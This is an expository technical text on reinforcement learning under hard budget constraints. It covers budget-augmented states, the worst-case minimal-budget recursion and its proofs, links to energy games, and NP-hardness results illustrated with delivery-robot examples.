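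Corresponding histories also have the same probability in the two problems. Their starting probabilities are equal, and each step multiplies them by the chance that the policy chooses action $a$ and by $P(s',c\mid s,a)$, which are the same in both problems. A policy and its counterpart therefore have the same expected reward. A run exceeds the budget in the original problem exactly when the remaining budget falls below zero in the augmented one, so a policy is feasible if and only if its counterpart is.

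The second step removes the need for the full history. Castellano and colleagues define a failure signal that is 1 when a cost exceeds the remaining budget and 0 otherwise. Since this signal is never negative, its expected total is zero only if failure has probability zero. The hard budget on the original cost therefore becomes an average-cost constraint on failures, with a limit of zero. Memoryless policies are sufficient for average-cost constraints, and in the augmented problem a memoryless policy depends only on the current state and remaining budget, $(s,b)$.

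In the depot example, the visit-probability formula now averages the robot's choices separately at (depot, 3) and (depot, 1), so it no longer combines runs where collecting is safe with runs where it is not.

Castellano and colleagues assume for this second step that every policy eventually ends the run. Their example breaks this assumption because an agent could go left forever, but such an agent would exceed any finite budget. Runs of fixed length always meet the assumption.

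McMahan and Zhu prove a similar result for costs of any size, including negative ones. Intuitively, if two runs reach the same state at the same step with the same remaining budget, but by different routes, then any plan for the remaining steps has the same chances of later rewards and costs in both. The plan is also safe in one run exactly when it is safe in the other. Rewards already earned don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to every plan, so the best plan for one run is also best for the other. The formal proof works backwards from the last step to show that the policy has the highest possible value, and forwards from the first to show that its costs stay within the budget.

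This reasoning about single runs does not work under an average-cost constraint. With an average limit of 3.5, the robot may collect in three quarters of its runs. Whether it may collect after a high-cost drive depends on what it would have done after a low-cost one. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found that limits on expected visit frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal policy to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Constraints on individual runs do not cause this problem.

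### Why randomising brings no gain

Without constraints, an agent never has to randomise, because some deterministic policy based on the current state is optimal from every starting point, a standard result stated in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Under an average-cost constraint, an optimal deterministic policy may not exist, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes. If the limit on average cost at the depot is 3, a memoryless robot has to choose at random whether to collect in order to earn 5, because always collecting exceeds the limit and never collecting earns nothing.

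The agent usually needs to randomise only a little. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages over endless runs, an agent with $K$ constraints never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a comparable bound for discounted totals. With a single constraint on a long-run average, the agent can also alternate between actions instead of randomising, which requires some memory. Similarly, the robot that collects only when 3 units remain relies on the random amount of budget the drive uses instead of randomising its own choice.

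Under a hard budget, coins are unnecessary. McMahan and Zhu prove this for anytime constraints by converting any randomised policy $\pi$ into a deterministic one, $\pi'$. After each history $h$ ending in state $s$, the new policy takes the best action among those that $\pi$ might have taken:

$$\pi'(h)\in\arg\max_{a:\ \pi(a\mid h)>0}\Big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big(V^\pi(h,a,c,s')\big)\Big).$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the expected reward still to come if the agent continues with $\pi$. The change cannot lower the expected reward, because the best of several values is at least as high as their weighted average. Every run possible under $\pi'$ was already possible under $\pi$, so if no run under $\pi$ exceeds the budget, no run under $\pi'$ does either. The conversion needs no extra memory if the original policy already depends only on $(s,b)$.

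The same conversion can break an average-cost constraint. Suppose the robot collects with probability one half, for a mean cost of 3. The conversion makes it always collect, because that is the better of the two actions. This removes the low-cost runs and raises the mean cost to 4. A hard budget avoids this problem because removing runs cannot raise the maximum cost. Chance constraints do not avoid it, and in this example the share of runs that exceed the budget rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

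A designer with a hard budget can therefore require a deterministic policy, which is easier to predict and check, without giving up any reward. This applies to the agent's final policy. While it is still learning, the agent may have reasons to try actions at random.

### Earlier and later uses of the idea

Sootla and colleagues trace the remaining budget to control theory. Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, study a controller that has to steer a system to a target with limited fuel while an unknown disturbance pushes it off course. They add a reserve $k$ to the state and let control effort $u$ drain it:

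$$\dot k(t)=-\lVert u(t)\rVert^2_{R(t)},\qquad k(t)\ge 0.$$

The matrix $R(t)$ sets how much each kind of effort reduces the reserve. The strategy depends on time, position and reserve, and it must reach the target under every disturbance within known bounds, so the method doesn't use probabilities. Daryin and Kurzhanski cite work from 1965 and 2001 on the version without disturbances. Confusingly for a modern reader, they call the limit on total effort "soft" and limits that apply at each moment "hard", although the controller may never break either.

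Research on risk uses a similar variable. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) minimise the CVaR of a discounted total cost. Once the threshold in the CVaR formula is fixed, the problem is to minimise the expected excess above it, which is an ordinary MDP if the state includes what remains of the threshold. Each cost changes this remainder as it would a discounted remaining budget. Bäuerle and Ott call the remainder a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it contains everything in the history that matters for the decision. Unlike a budget, the threshold is not given in advance, so they also optimise over its starting value. As the fraction of runs in the tail shrinks to zero, their objective becomes the worst possible cost.

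What the agent has to remember depends on the constraint. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) limits the probability that a system ever enters a forbidden state. Feasible policies again depend on history in general, but the method adds two yes-or-no variables, one of which marks the first violation, and a number between 0 and 1, instead of a running total of costs.

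Other recent work adds the remaining budget to the agent's input. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for agents that learn from recorded runs. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes the initial and remaining budgets in the text that a language-model agent reads at each turn. The trained agents adapted to budgets not seen in training, but penalties in the reward do not guarantee that an agent stays within its budget.

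A record of past costs can be useful even where the optimal policy does not need one. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study constraints on long-run averages and assume that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but they still add the accumulated violation to the state. Lagrangian methods keep changing the penalty weight, which changes the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. With the violation in the state, the penalty can grow or shrink while the reward function stays fixed. This lets Yu and colleagues prove tighter bounds on lost reward and on violations than earlier efficient algorithms had in that setting.

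## Why does the guarantee need a recursion over worst cases?

An agent that tracks its remaining budget also has to account for how much of that budget each action may require. The action's immediate cost is not a sufficient measure, because a low-cost action can lead to a state from which every continuation exceeds the budget.

### A shortcut with a rare bad outcome

Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 5. It can take a long road, which costs 4, or a shortcut, which costs 1. With probability 0.01 the shortcut ends in mud, and getting out costs another 8. The shortcut's expected cost is $1+0.01\times 8=1.08$, well below the cost of the long road.

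Suppose the robot may take any action whose expected cost through the end of the run is at most its remaining budget. Both routes pass this check at the start. But if the robot takes the shortcut and lands in the mud, it has 4 units left and needs 8. No action then passes the check, and the robot cannot undo its choice of route. A robot that always takes the shortcut lands in the mud in about one run in a hundred, and each of those runs costs 9.

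Checking only the next cost fails for the same reason. The shortcut costs 1 unit and the robot has 5 units of budget, so the check allows it. The check counts the 8 units only when the robot can no longer avoid them.

An action's minimal budget is the smallest remaining budget with which the robot can take that action and continue without any possible overrun. The shortcut's minimal budget is 9 units, 1 for the shortcut and 8 for the mud. The long road's is 4, so a robot with 5 units has to take the long road.

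Here the worst case is easy to see. In a longer task, the worst outcome of an action depends on what the agent does next, and the right next action depends on the worst outcome of each later action. The minimal budgets of different states therefore depend on one another.

### From the barrier function to the minimal budget

In the augmented problem, an infinite penalty for overruns already keeps the agent within its budget. Castellano and colleagues separate this penalty from the reward by defining a barrier function. The barrier $\mathcal{B}(s,b,a)$ is 0 if some policy can rule out an overrun after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with remaining budget $b$, and minus infinity if no policy can. Adding the barrier to the expected reward leaves the value of a safe action unchanged and lowers the value of an unsafe one to minus infinity.

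The barrier function obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

$$\mathcal{B}(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\mathbb{I}(c\le b)+\max_{a'}\mathcal{B}(s',b-c,a')\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 0 if the condition in brackets holds and minus infinity if it does not. Every quantity in the average is either 0 or minus infinity, so the average equals the minimum over possible outcomes, whatever their probabilities.

Extra budget never makes a safe action unsafe, because a total cost of at most $b$ is also at most $b+1$. Each state-action pair therefore has a minimal budget $k(s,a)$, which is infinite if no budget is enough. The barrier is 0 when the budget is at least $k(s,a)$ and minus infinity when it is smaller.

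Castellano and colleagues derive a recursion for it when damage comes in single units. Let $d(s,a,s')$ be 1 if damage can occur when action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, and 0 if it cannot. If damage sometimes occurs on that move and sometimes does not, $d$ is 1. An action is safe with budget $b$ exactly when, after every possible next state, the agent still has enough for at least one action:

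$$b-d(s,a,s')\ \ge\ \min_{a'}k(s',a')\qquad\text{for every possible } s'.$$

The smallest $b$ that satisfies all of these conditions is

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big(d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big).$$

In the left-right task, the worst-case recursion gives going right a minimal budget of 0, because it ends the run without damage. Going left has a minimal budget of $1+\min(k(\text{left}),0)=1$, so the agent may go left as long as it has at least one unit remaining. This holds whether going left always causes damage or does so with probability 0.6.

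Nothing in the derivation depends on damage being 0 or 1. For costs of any nonnegative size, the same steps give

$$k(s,a)=\max_{(s',c):\,P(s',c\mid s,a)>0}\Big(c+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big),$$

with a minimal budget of zero once the run has ended. For the shortcut, the two possible outcomes give $1+0$ and $1+8$, and the larger is 9.

The smallest achievable expected cost has almost the same recursion:

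$$J(s,a)=\sum_{s',c}P(s',c\mid s,a)\Big(c+\min_{a'}J(s',a')\Big).$$

To compute expected cost, one multiplies each next state's value by its probability and adds up the results. For a hard budget, one instead takes the largest value among the next states with nonzero probability. Nothing else changes, so McMahan treats both limits in a single framework.

### Why chance gets a maximum and the agent a minimum

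The agent's budget has to cover the outcome that requires the most, because the agent does not control what its action leads to. It then picks its next action, so at that point it needs only enough for the safe way to continue that requires the least. If a robot in the mud could use 8 units to drive out or 3 to call a tow truck, it would need 3 units there, and the shortcut's minimal budget would fall from 9 to 4.

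The minimum is inside the maximum because the agent chooses after it sees the outcome. Suppose a path leads to a fork where one of the two branches is flooded, and crossing the flooded branch uses 8 units of the budget. A robot that can see which branch is flooded takes the dry one, so the fork adds nothing to its minimal budget. If it had to choose in advance, it would need 8 more units, because either branch might be the flooded one.

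Changing the details of the shortcut shows how differently the expected cost and the minimal budget respond:

| What can follow the shortcut | Expected cost | Minimal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mud with probability 0.01, 8 to get out | 1.08 | 9 |
| Mud with probability 0.5, 8 to get out | 5 | 9 |
| Mud with probability one in a million, 8 to get out | 1.000008 | 9 |
| No mud | 1 | 1 |
| Mud with probability 0.01, 8 to drive out or 3 for a tow | 1.03 | 4 |
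| Mud with probability 0.01, repeated attempts at 1 each | 1.02 | infinite |

In the first three rows, the probability of mud changes by a factor of 500,000 and the minimal budget stays at 9. It drops to 1 only when mud becomes impossible. Castellano and colleagues prove more generally that two models of an environment have the same minimal budgets if the same outcomes are possible in both, even if every probability differs. An agent can therefore learn minimal budgets from samples without estimating any probabilities accurately.

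In the last row, each attempt to get out of the mud costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The robot needs two attempts on average, so the expected cost is lower than with the tow truck. But it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $2^{-n}$, which is never zero, so no finite budget covers every run. If a run could last at most 20 steps, the minimal budget would be 20: 1 for the shortcut and 19 for the attempts. When success depends on retrying, a hard budget may be impossible to guarantee, or may depend entirely on when the run is cut off.

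### The proof in both directions

An action is permitted if its minimal budget is at most the remaining budget, $k(s,a)\le b$. This rule must keep the agent within its budget, and it should not exclude any action that could have been safe.

Suppose that the agent takes a permitted action $a$. For every possible outcome $(s',c)$, the recursion gives

$$c+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\ \le\ k(s,a)\ \le\ b.$$

Subtracting $c$ shows that the new remaining budget is large enough for at least one action in the next state:

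$$b-c\ \ge\ \min_{a'}k(s',a')\ \ge\ 0.$$

The agent has not exceeded its budget, and the action with the smallest minimal budget in $s'$ is permitted. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that takes only permitted actions never exceeds its budget and always has a permitted action available.

Now suppose that the agent takes an action with $k(s,a)>b$. By the recursion, some possible outcome $(s',c)$ satisfies

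$$c+\min_{a'}k(s',a')>b,$$

so $b-c<k(s',a')$ for every action $a'$. After that outcome, the agent has no permitted action. Whatever it does next, another possible outcome leaves it in the same position one step later. In a run of fixed length this can continue until the end, where the minimal budget is zero and the remaining budget is still smaller, that is, below zero. Each of these outcomes has a probability above zero, and so does the whole sequence. An overrun is therefore possible whatever the agent does after $a$. Randomising its later actions does not help, because the argument covers every action it might draw.

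If runs have no fixed length, there is no last step to reach. Let $k_n(s,a)$ be the budget needed for just the next $n$ steps, which rises towards $k(s,a)$ as $n$ grows. If $k(s,a)$ exceeds $b$, then $k_n(s,a)$ also exceeds $b$ for some $n$, and the argument shows that an overrun is possible within $n$ steps.

Castellano and colleagues express the result as a description of all feasible policies that depend on the state and the remaining budget. They are the policies that never choose an action whose minimal budget exceeds what remains. This makes the search for reward simpler too, since it can ignore infinite penalties and consider permitted actions only:

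$$V^*(s,b)=\max_{a:\,k(s,a)\le b}\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s',c}P(s',c\mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b-c)\Big).$$

The agent can also skip planning for any state where every action needs more than the full budget, because a feasible policy never enters such a state. With a budget of 5, the mud is one of these states.

### When the budget can grow again

With negative costs, such as refuelling, the recursion needs a floor at zero to enforce an anytime constraint:

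$$k(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{(s',c):\,P(s',c\mid s,a)>0}\big(c+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\big)\Big).$$

The vehicle with the 50-litre tank burns 60 litres on one leg and then takes on 40 at a pump. Without the floor, the minimal budget at the pump would be −40, and the leg before it would appear to need only $60-40=20$ litres. With the floor, the minimal budget at the pump is 0, so the leg needs 60 litres, more than the tank holds.

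The proof barely changes. A permitted action leaves a budget of at least $\min_{a'}k(s',a')$, and the floor keeps this number from going negative, so the agent stays within its budget at every moment. If the limit applies only to the final total of a run of fixed length, the floor is omitted and minimal budgets can be negative. McMahan's versions of the two constraints differ only in this floor.

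McMahan and Zhu write that the techniques of Castellano's group do not generalise to their own setting, where costs can take any value. The recursion does carry over, and Brim, Chaloupka and colleagues (2011) had already solved it, with the floor, for energy games in *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Games*. In these games, two players take turns to move along the edges of a graph, and each edge adds or drains energy. One player tries to keep the energy from ever falling below zero, while the other tries to exhaust it. The least starting energy that guarantees the first player's survival corresponds to the minimal budget, with an opponent in place of chance.

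The anytime constraint alone does not model the size of the tank when refuelling is treated as a negative cost, because it limits how far the running total can rise but not how far it can fall. Suppose the vehicle reaches the pump before the 60-litre leg. The recursion gives the pump a minimal budget of $-40+60=20$, but a vehicle that arrives with 20 litres and takes on 40 would have to carry 60 litres in a 50-litre tank.

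*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with special states where the vehicle refills to capacity. At such a state, the minimal load is zero if a full tank is enough to continue and infinite if it is not. In one of the paper's examples, the capacity is 20, driving to the charging station uses 2 units and driving back uses 1. A vehicle that starts with only 2 units can repeat this loop forever, returning with 19 units each time, although its total consumption grows without limit.

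A second action in the same example leads towards a target but may need more energy. Blahoudek and colleagues' policy takes this action when the vehicle has at least 10 units of energy and otherwise heads for the charger. The vehicle needs to store only a few thresholds to follow such a policy, rather than an instruction for every possible battery level.

### Computing the minimal budget

The algorithm starts by setting every minimal budget to zero. In each round, it inserts the current numbers into the right-hand side of the recursion to obtain new ones:

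$$k_0(s,a)=0,\qquad k_{n+1}(s,a)=\max_{(s',c):\,P(s',c\mid s,a)>0}\Big(c+\min_{a'}k_n(s',a')\Big).$$

It stops when a round changes nothing. For the delivery robot, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Getting out of the mud | Shortcut | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

After one round, the shortcut appears to need 1 unit because the algorithm has looked only one step ahead. The second round accounts for the mud. In general, $k_n(s,a)$ is exactly the budget the agent needs to get through $n$ steps. *Fast Algorithms for Energy Games in Special Cases* (2023) proves this for energy games by induction in both directions, and bounds the running time by the number of rounds times the number of edges in the graph.

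If a run has a fixed length $H$, then $H$ rounds are enough, and $k_n$ is the minimal budget when $n$ steps remain. McMahan shows that this kind of backward induction finds the lowest-cost policy in time proportional to the product of $H$, the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

For runs of unlimited length, the starting point matters because the recursion usually has many solutions. Suppose that an action costs nothing, ends the run half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If it is the only action, its minimal budget satisfies

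$$k=\max(0+k,\ 0+0)=k.$$

Every nonnegative number solves this equation, although the action is harmless and its true minimal budget is 0. An algorithm that started at 7 would stay at 7. Castellano and colleagues point out that their version of the recursion has extra solutions for a more general reason. Adding the same whole number to every minimal budget raises both sides equally, so the result is also a solution.

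The smallest solution permits every action that can be taken safely, while larger solutions are safe but too restrictive. The first half of the proof works for any nonnegative solution, so an agent that relies on one never overruns its budget. The second half fails for larger solutions because a number above the true minimal budget can exclude actions that the agent could have taken safely. For example, with the solution 7, a robot with 5 units would refuse the harmless action.

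Starting the algorithm at zero leads to that smallest solution. Every true minimal budget is at least zero, and raising the numbers on the right-hand side never lowers the result, so the algorithm's numbers rise towards a limit without exceeding the true minimal budgets. The limit is itself a nonnegative solution, so by the first half of the proof it is enough to prevent overruns. It therefore cannot be below the true minimal budgets, so it equals them.

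Brim and colleagues give the same reasoning in a slightly more general form. Safety requires only that each number be at least as large as the right-hand side of the recursion, because the first half of the proof then goes through unchanged. This is useful when only estimates of the minimal budgets are available. Overestimates that satisfy the inequality reduce reward somewhat but do not cause overruns, whereas an underestimate can. For example, if the robot used an estimate of 5 units for the shortcut instead of 9, it would take the shortcut.

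### Making the procedure stop

Minimal budgets can also be infinite, as in the mud, where each attempt uses 1 unit and may fail. The algorithm then produces 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. But an action that requires 6 units and one that requires infinitely many are both over budget for a robot with 5, so the algorithm can record every number above 5 as 6, meaning "too much". The sequence then stops increasing at 6.

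This cap does not change the smaller numbers if costs are never negative. An action with a minimal budget of at most 5 cannot have a possible outcome after which the agent needs more than 5, so its calculation never uses a capped number. The cap also limits the number of rounds. If costs are whole numbers, each minimal budget can rise at most $B+1$ times, and every round except the last raises at least one of them.

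When costs can be negative, a cap just above the budget can give wrong answers, because an agent may earn credit before it reaches an expensive stretch. Brim and colleagues use a higher cap, the sum over all states of the largest cost that can occur there. A finite minimal budget cannot exceed this sum, because it comes from a stretch of the run that visits no state twice. If a worst-case run returned to a state with less energy, the opponent could repeat the loop until the energy ran out, and no starting amount would be enough. *A Lattice-Theoretical View of Strategy Iteration* (2022) confirms for energy games that a cap leaves the smallest solution unchanged if no true value exceeds the cap.

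Brim and colleagues also save work by recalculating a number only when one of the numbers it depends on has changed. In one of their examples, three of the five positions soon reach their final values, while the values of the other two keep rising in response to each other until both reach the cap. The running time is at most proportional to the number of edges times the cap, so it can be long when costs are large numbers. Blahoudek and colleagues find the minimal loads for their model with charging stations in time that grows only with the number of digits in the costs and the capacity.

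### When one step is enough

The recursion becomes much simpler if the agent can always stop spending. Suppose that every state has an action that costs nothing. The agent can then take free actions for the rest of the run, so $\min_{a'}k(s',a')=0$ in every state, and the recursion reduces to

$$k(s,a)=\max_{c\ \text{possible after}\ (s,a)}c.$$

Where costs are never negative, the agent only has to check that the largest possible next cost fits within its remaining budget. This check was enough at the depot in the previous example, where the robot could always skip the parcel, and in the left-right task, where it could always go right. If a robot in the mud could switch itself off at no cost, the shortcut's minimal budget would be 1.

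McMahan and Zhu use this one-step check to list the combinations of state and cost so far that their planning method has to consider. They start with the initial state and a cost of zero, then add every combination that can follow from an action that passes the check. They acknowledge that the list may include dead ends, which are combinations from which the agent cannot continue safely. In the shortcut example, the list would include being in the mud with 1 unit spent, where no action is allowed. Their method still finds the right policy, because a dead end has a value of minus infinity and planning carries that value back to the shortcut. They prove that the list contains no dead ends if every state has an action that is certain to cost nothing.

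Whether stopping is free depends on the task. An online buyer can simply stop buying, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair, and if a robot switches itself off in the mud, somebody else may have to recover it. If stopping always costs at most a fixed amount, say 2, the agent can keep that much in reserve, and any action whose largest possible cost is at most $b-2$ is safe. The full recursion may permit further actions because it accounts for states where stopping costs less.

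### Chance as an opponent

The worst-case recursion is older than the work on hard budgets. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected cost can be a treacherous basis for decisions and proposed a minimax criterion in its place. Under this criterion, the agent looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case total cost, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The corresponding recursion is

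$$\hat Q(s,a)=\max_{(s',c):\,P(s',c\mid s,a)>0}\Big(c+\gamma\min_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big).$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is the recursion for the minimal budget. With $\gamma$ below 1, it has only one finite solution, so the starting point of the calculation doesn't affect the result. Heger gave dynamic-programming algorithms for the criterion and a learning algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning. $\hat Q$-learning is the worst-case counterpart of Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience.

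An agent that follows Heger's criterion takes the long road whatever its budget, because the worst case there is 4 instead of 9. Under a hard budget, the worst case only determines which actions the agent may take, and the agent chooses among them by expected reward. If the budget is 9 or more, it may take either route. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes worst-case optimality as "typically too restrictive". A larger budget relaxes the restriction, but ignoring probabilities still reduces reward when the budget is tight.

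The maximum over outcomes can be read as the move of an opponent who picks whatever hurts the agent most. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, show that planning against this opponent is no more cautious than a hard budget requires, even though outcomes actually occur by chance. A policy that keeps the energy level from falling below zero against every opponent also does so when chance makes the moves. Conversely, if some opponent can defeat a policy, the energy level falls below zero after a finite number of moves. Chance makes those same moves with positive probability, so the policy does not succeed with probability one.

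This argument relies on an overrun showing up within a finite number of steps. It fails for long-run averages, as Chatterjee and Doyen also show. Suppose that each step costs 1 or returns 1, with equal probability. Over an endless run, the average cost per step is 0 with probability one. An opponent would choose the cost every time and push the average to 1, so treating chance as an opponent would wrongly suggest that an average of 0 is unattainable. But when the limit is on the running total, chance can produce the same overrun as an opponent. An agent with a budget of 5 exceeds it if the first six steps all cost 1, which happens with probability $1/64$.

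## How hard is it to compute the best policy within a hard budget?

The worst-case recursion identifies which actions are safe with a given remaining budget. Finding the safe policy that earns the most reward is a separate and much harder problem.

Without a budget, solving the recursion for the best policy over runs of a fixed length $H$ takes time proportional to $HS^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With a hard budget, the best achievable reward also depends on how much of the budget remains, and the number of possible remaining budgets can double with every step.

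### Parcels in a knapsack

A robot with a budget of 10 units of charge passes three depots in a fixed order. At each depot it can collect a parcel or leave it.

| Parcel | Charge needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

Skipping a parcel uses no charge, so collecting one is safe whenever it fits within the remaining budget. This rule keeps the robot within budget but doesn't determine which parcels it should collect. Parcel A has the highest reward per unit of charge, but a robot that collects it has only 4 units left and earns 12 in total. If it collects B and C instead, it earns 18.

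Computing the best policy within a hard budget is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu show this by turning any knapsack problem into a planning problem with one state and two actions. At step $i$, the agent either takes item $i$, which earns its value and costs its weight, or leaves it, which earns and costs nothing. The budget is the weight limit, so a policy within the budget can earn at least $v$ exactly when some set of items within the weight limit is worth at least $v$. Allowing randomised policies doesn't change this, because under a hard budget some deterministic policy always earns at least as much.

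This makes the planning problem NP-hard, which means that if an algorithm always solved it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Trying every selection becomes impractical as the number of parcels grows, since 50 parcels already allow more than $10^{15}$ selections.

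The problem is hard because the agent must take each item whole or not at all. Rare outcomes play no part, since the construction involves no randomness. Under an average limit of 10, the robot could collect A in every run and B in four fifths of its runs, for a mean cost of $6+0.8\times5=10$ and a mean reward of $12+0.8\times9=19.2$. A linear program finds such a policy in polynomial time, but 80 per cent of the runs use 11 units. McMahan notes that planning under an average limit is also NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic.

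### Two budgets

With a single budget, the recursion finds a feasible policy whenever one exists, because the agent can always choose the continuation that requires the least budget. Even finding a feasible policy, which is easier than finding the best one, becomes NP-hard when there are two budgets.

Suppose a robot has two batteries with 15 units each. It must do five jobs that need 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units, and it chooses one battery for each job. The jobs need 30 units in total, so each battery has to supply exactly 15. This only works if one battery powers the jobs that need 8 and 7 units and the other powers the rest. If the robot uses different batteries for the first two jobs, it has 7 and 8 units left. Either battery could then power any one of the remaining jobs, but there is no way to divide all three between them.

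The partition problem, which asks for a way to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu convert it into a planning problem in which each number is a cost that the agent assigns to one of two budgets.

The recursion no longer works because there is no single smallest requirement. One continuation may need 8 units from the first battery and 7 from the second, while another needs 7 and 8. Neither uses less of both batteries, so a planner has to keep both requirements, and the number of requirements it keeps can double with each job.

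The problem remains hard even if we accept less reward. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing all five jobs. An algorithm that always returned a feasible policy, even one with a small fraction of the best reward, would also solve the partition problem. McMahan and Zhu conclude that with two or more budgets, every guarantee of near-optimal reward within the budgets is NP-hard to achieve.

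### An exact method

These results concern the hardest cases, and many tasks are easier. McMahan and Zhu's exact method plans over pairs of a state and the cost so far, and it lists only the pairs the agent could reach. Without such a list, the cost so far could be any real number, so there would be infinitely many pairs.

The method builds the list forwards using the one-step check, which allows an action only if its largest possible cost $c_{\max}(s,a)$ still fits within the budget. If $\bar c$ is the cost so far, the lists for successive steps are

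$$\bar{\mathcal S}_0=\{(s_0,0)\},\qquad \bar{\mathcal S}_{t+1}=\big\{(s',\bar c+c):\ (s,\bar c)\in\bar{\mathcal S}_t,\ \bar c+c_{\max}(s,a)\le B,\ P(s',c\mid s,a)>0\big\}.$$

For the three parcels, the cost after the first depot is 0 or 6, and after the second it is 0, 5 or 6. A cost of 11 never appears because collecting both A and B fails the check. After the third depot, the cost can be 0, 5, 6 or 10. A robot can reach 5 by collecting only B or only C, and the method stores this total once.

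It then works backwards through the list with the ordinary Bellman equation. At the last depot, a robot that has spent 0 or 5 can collect C for a reward of 9, but one that has spent 6 cannot. At the second depot, a robot that has spent nothing can therefore earn $9+9=18$, but one that has spent 6 can earn nothing more. Collecting A at the first depot is worth $12+0=12$, and leaving it is worth 18.

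Dead ends on the list, such as being in the mud after the shortcut with too little budget left, have a value of minus infinity. If arriving by the shortcut is worth 10 and the probability of mud is 0.01, the value of taking it is

$$0.99\times10+0.01\times(-\infty)=-\infty.$$

If arriving by the long road is worth 8, the robot takes the road.

When a dead end lies many steps ahead, the same calculation repeats at each earlier step. An action is worth minus infinity if any of its possible outcomes is, and a pair of state and remaining budget is worth minus infinity if all its actions are. So an equation that averages over outcomes reproduces the worst-case recursion, which takes the maximum over outcomes and the minimum over actions. With one budget, a pair has a finite value exactly when the remaining budget covers the smallest minimal budget in that state.

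A planner could therefore compute the minimal budgets first and leave the dead ends off the list. This can shorten the list, but it does not remove the underlying difficulty, because the parcel problem has no dead ends.

### Cost diversity

How long the method takes depends on how many different totals the costs can add up to. McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity $D$ as the largest number of distinct costs so far that appear on the list at any one step. If each action has at most $n$ possible costs, the running time is at most proportional to

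$$HS^2A\,n\,D,$$

and storing the policy takes space proportional to $HSD$.

For the three parcels, $D$ is 4. If parcels need 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, every selection has a different total. With a large enough budget, $D$ then doubles with each parcel and exceeds $10^{15}$ with 50 parcels. But if all costs are non-negative whole numbers, $D$ is at most $B+1$. With a budget of 10 units, the robot has at most 11 totals to consider, however many parcels there are.

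Hard cases therefore need costs with many digits. McMahan and Zhu prove that if $k$ binary digits are enough to write each cost, then with $d$ budgets

$$D\le H^d\,2^{(k+1)d}.$$

With one budget, 100 steps, and ten-bit costs, the bound is about 205,000. Planning takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the task.

This condition holds when damage comes in single units, as in the work of Castellano's group, because total damage can then take at most $H+1$ values. McMahan and Zhu object that computing minimal budgets need not lead to an efficient solution, since planning is NP-hard "even with a budget of 1". Their hardness claim holds when costs can be fractions, because dividing every weight in a knapsack problem by the weight limit gives a budget of 1, but it does not hold when damage comes in single units.

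McMahan and Zhu also observe that real computers store numbers with a fixed precision, so the method runs in polynomial time on them. They acknowledge that it can still require too much computation to be practical. With costs of 32 binary digits, the bound includes a factor of more than eight billion.

### Rounding the costs

Rounding costs reduces the number of totals, but the best reward can change abruptly when a cost changes slightly. If parcel B needed 5.01 units instead of 5, the robot could no longer collect both B and C, and its best reward would fall from 18 to 12. An approximation that rounds costs must therefore allow either some violation of the budget or a lower reward.

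McMahan and Zhu first relax the budget. They choose a unit $\ell$ and round every cost down to a multiple of it, so that the recorded total is

$$\hat c_{t+1}=\hat c_t+\Big\lfloor\frac{c_t}{\ell}\Big\rfloor\,\ell.$$

Rounding down removes less than one unit $\ell$ of cost per step, so the true total after $H$ steps exceeds the recorded total by at most $H\ell$. With $\ell=\varepsilon/H$, no run costs more than $B+\varepsilon$. The computed policy's reward is at least as high as the best reward achievable within the true budget, because any policy that stays within budget under the true costs also does so under the lower, rounded costs.

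Costs can also be negative, as when an agent refuels. An agent whose remaining budget covers the largest possible cost $c_{\max}$ at every remaining step can no longer exceed the budget. The method can treat all larger remaining budgets the same way, so it records at most $Hc_{\max}/\ell+2$ totals. For one budget, the running time is at most proportional to $H^5S^2A\,c_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the power of $H$ falls to three if all costs are positive.

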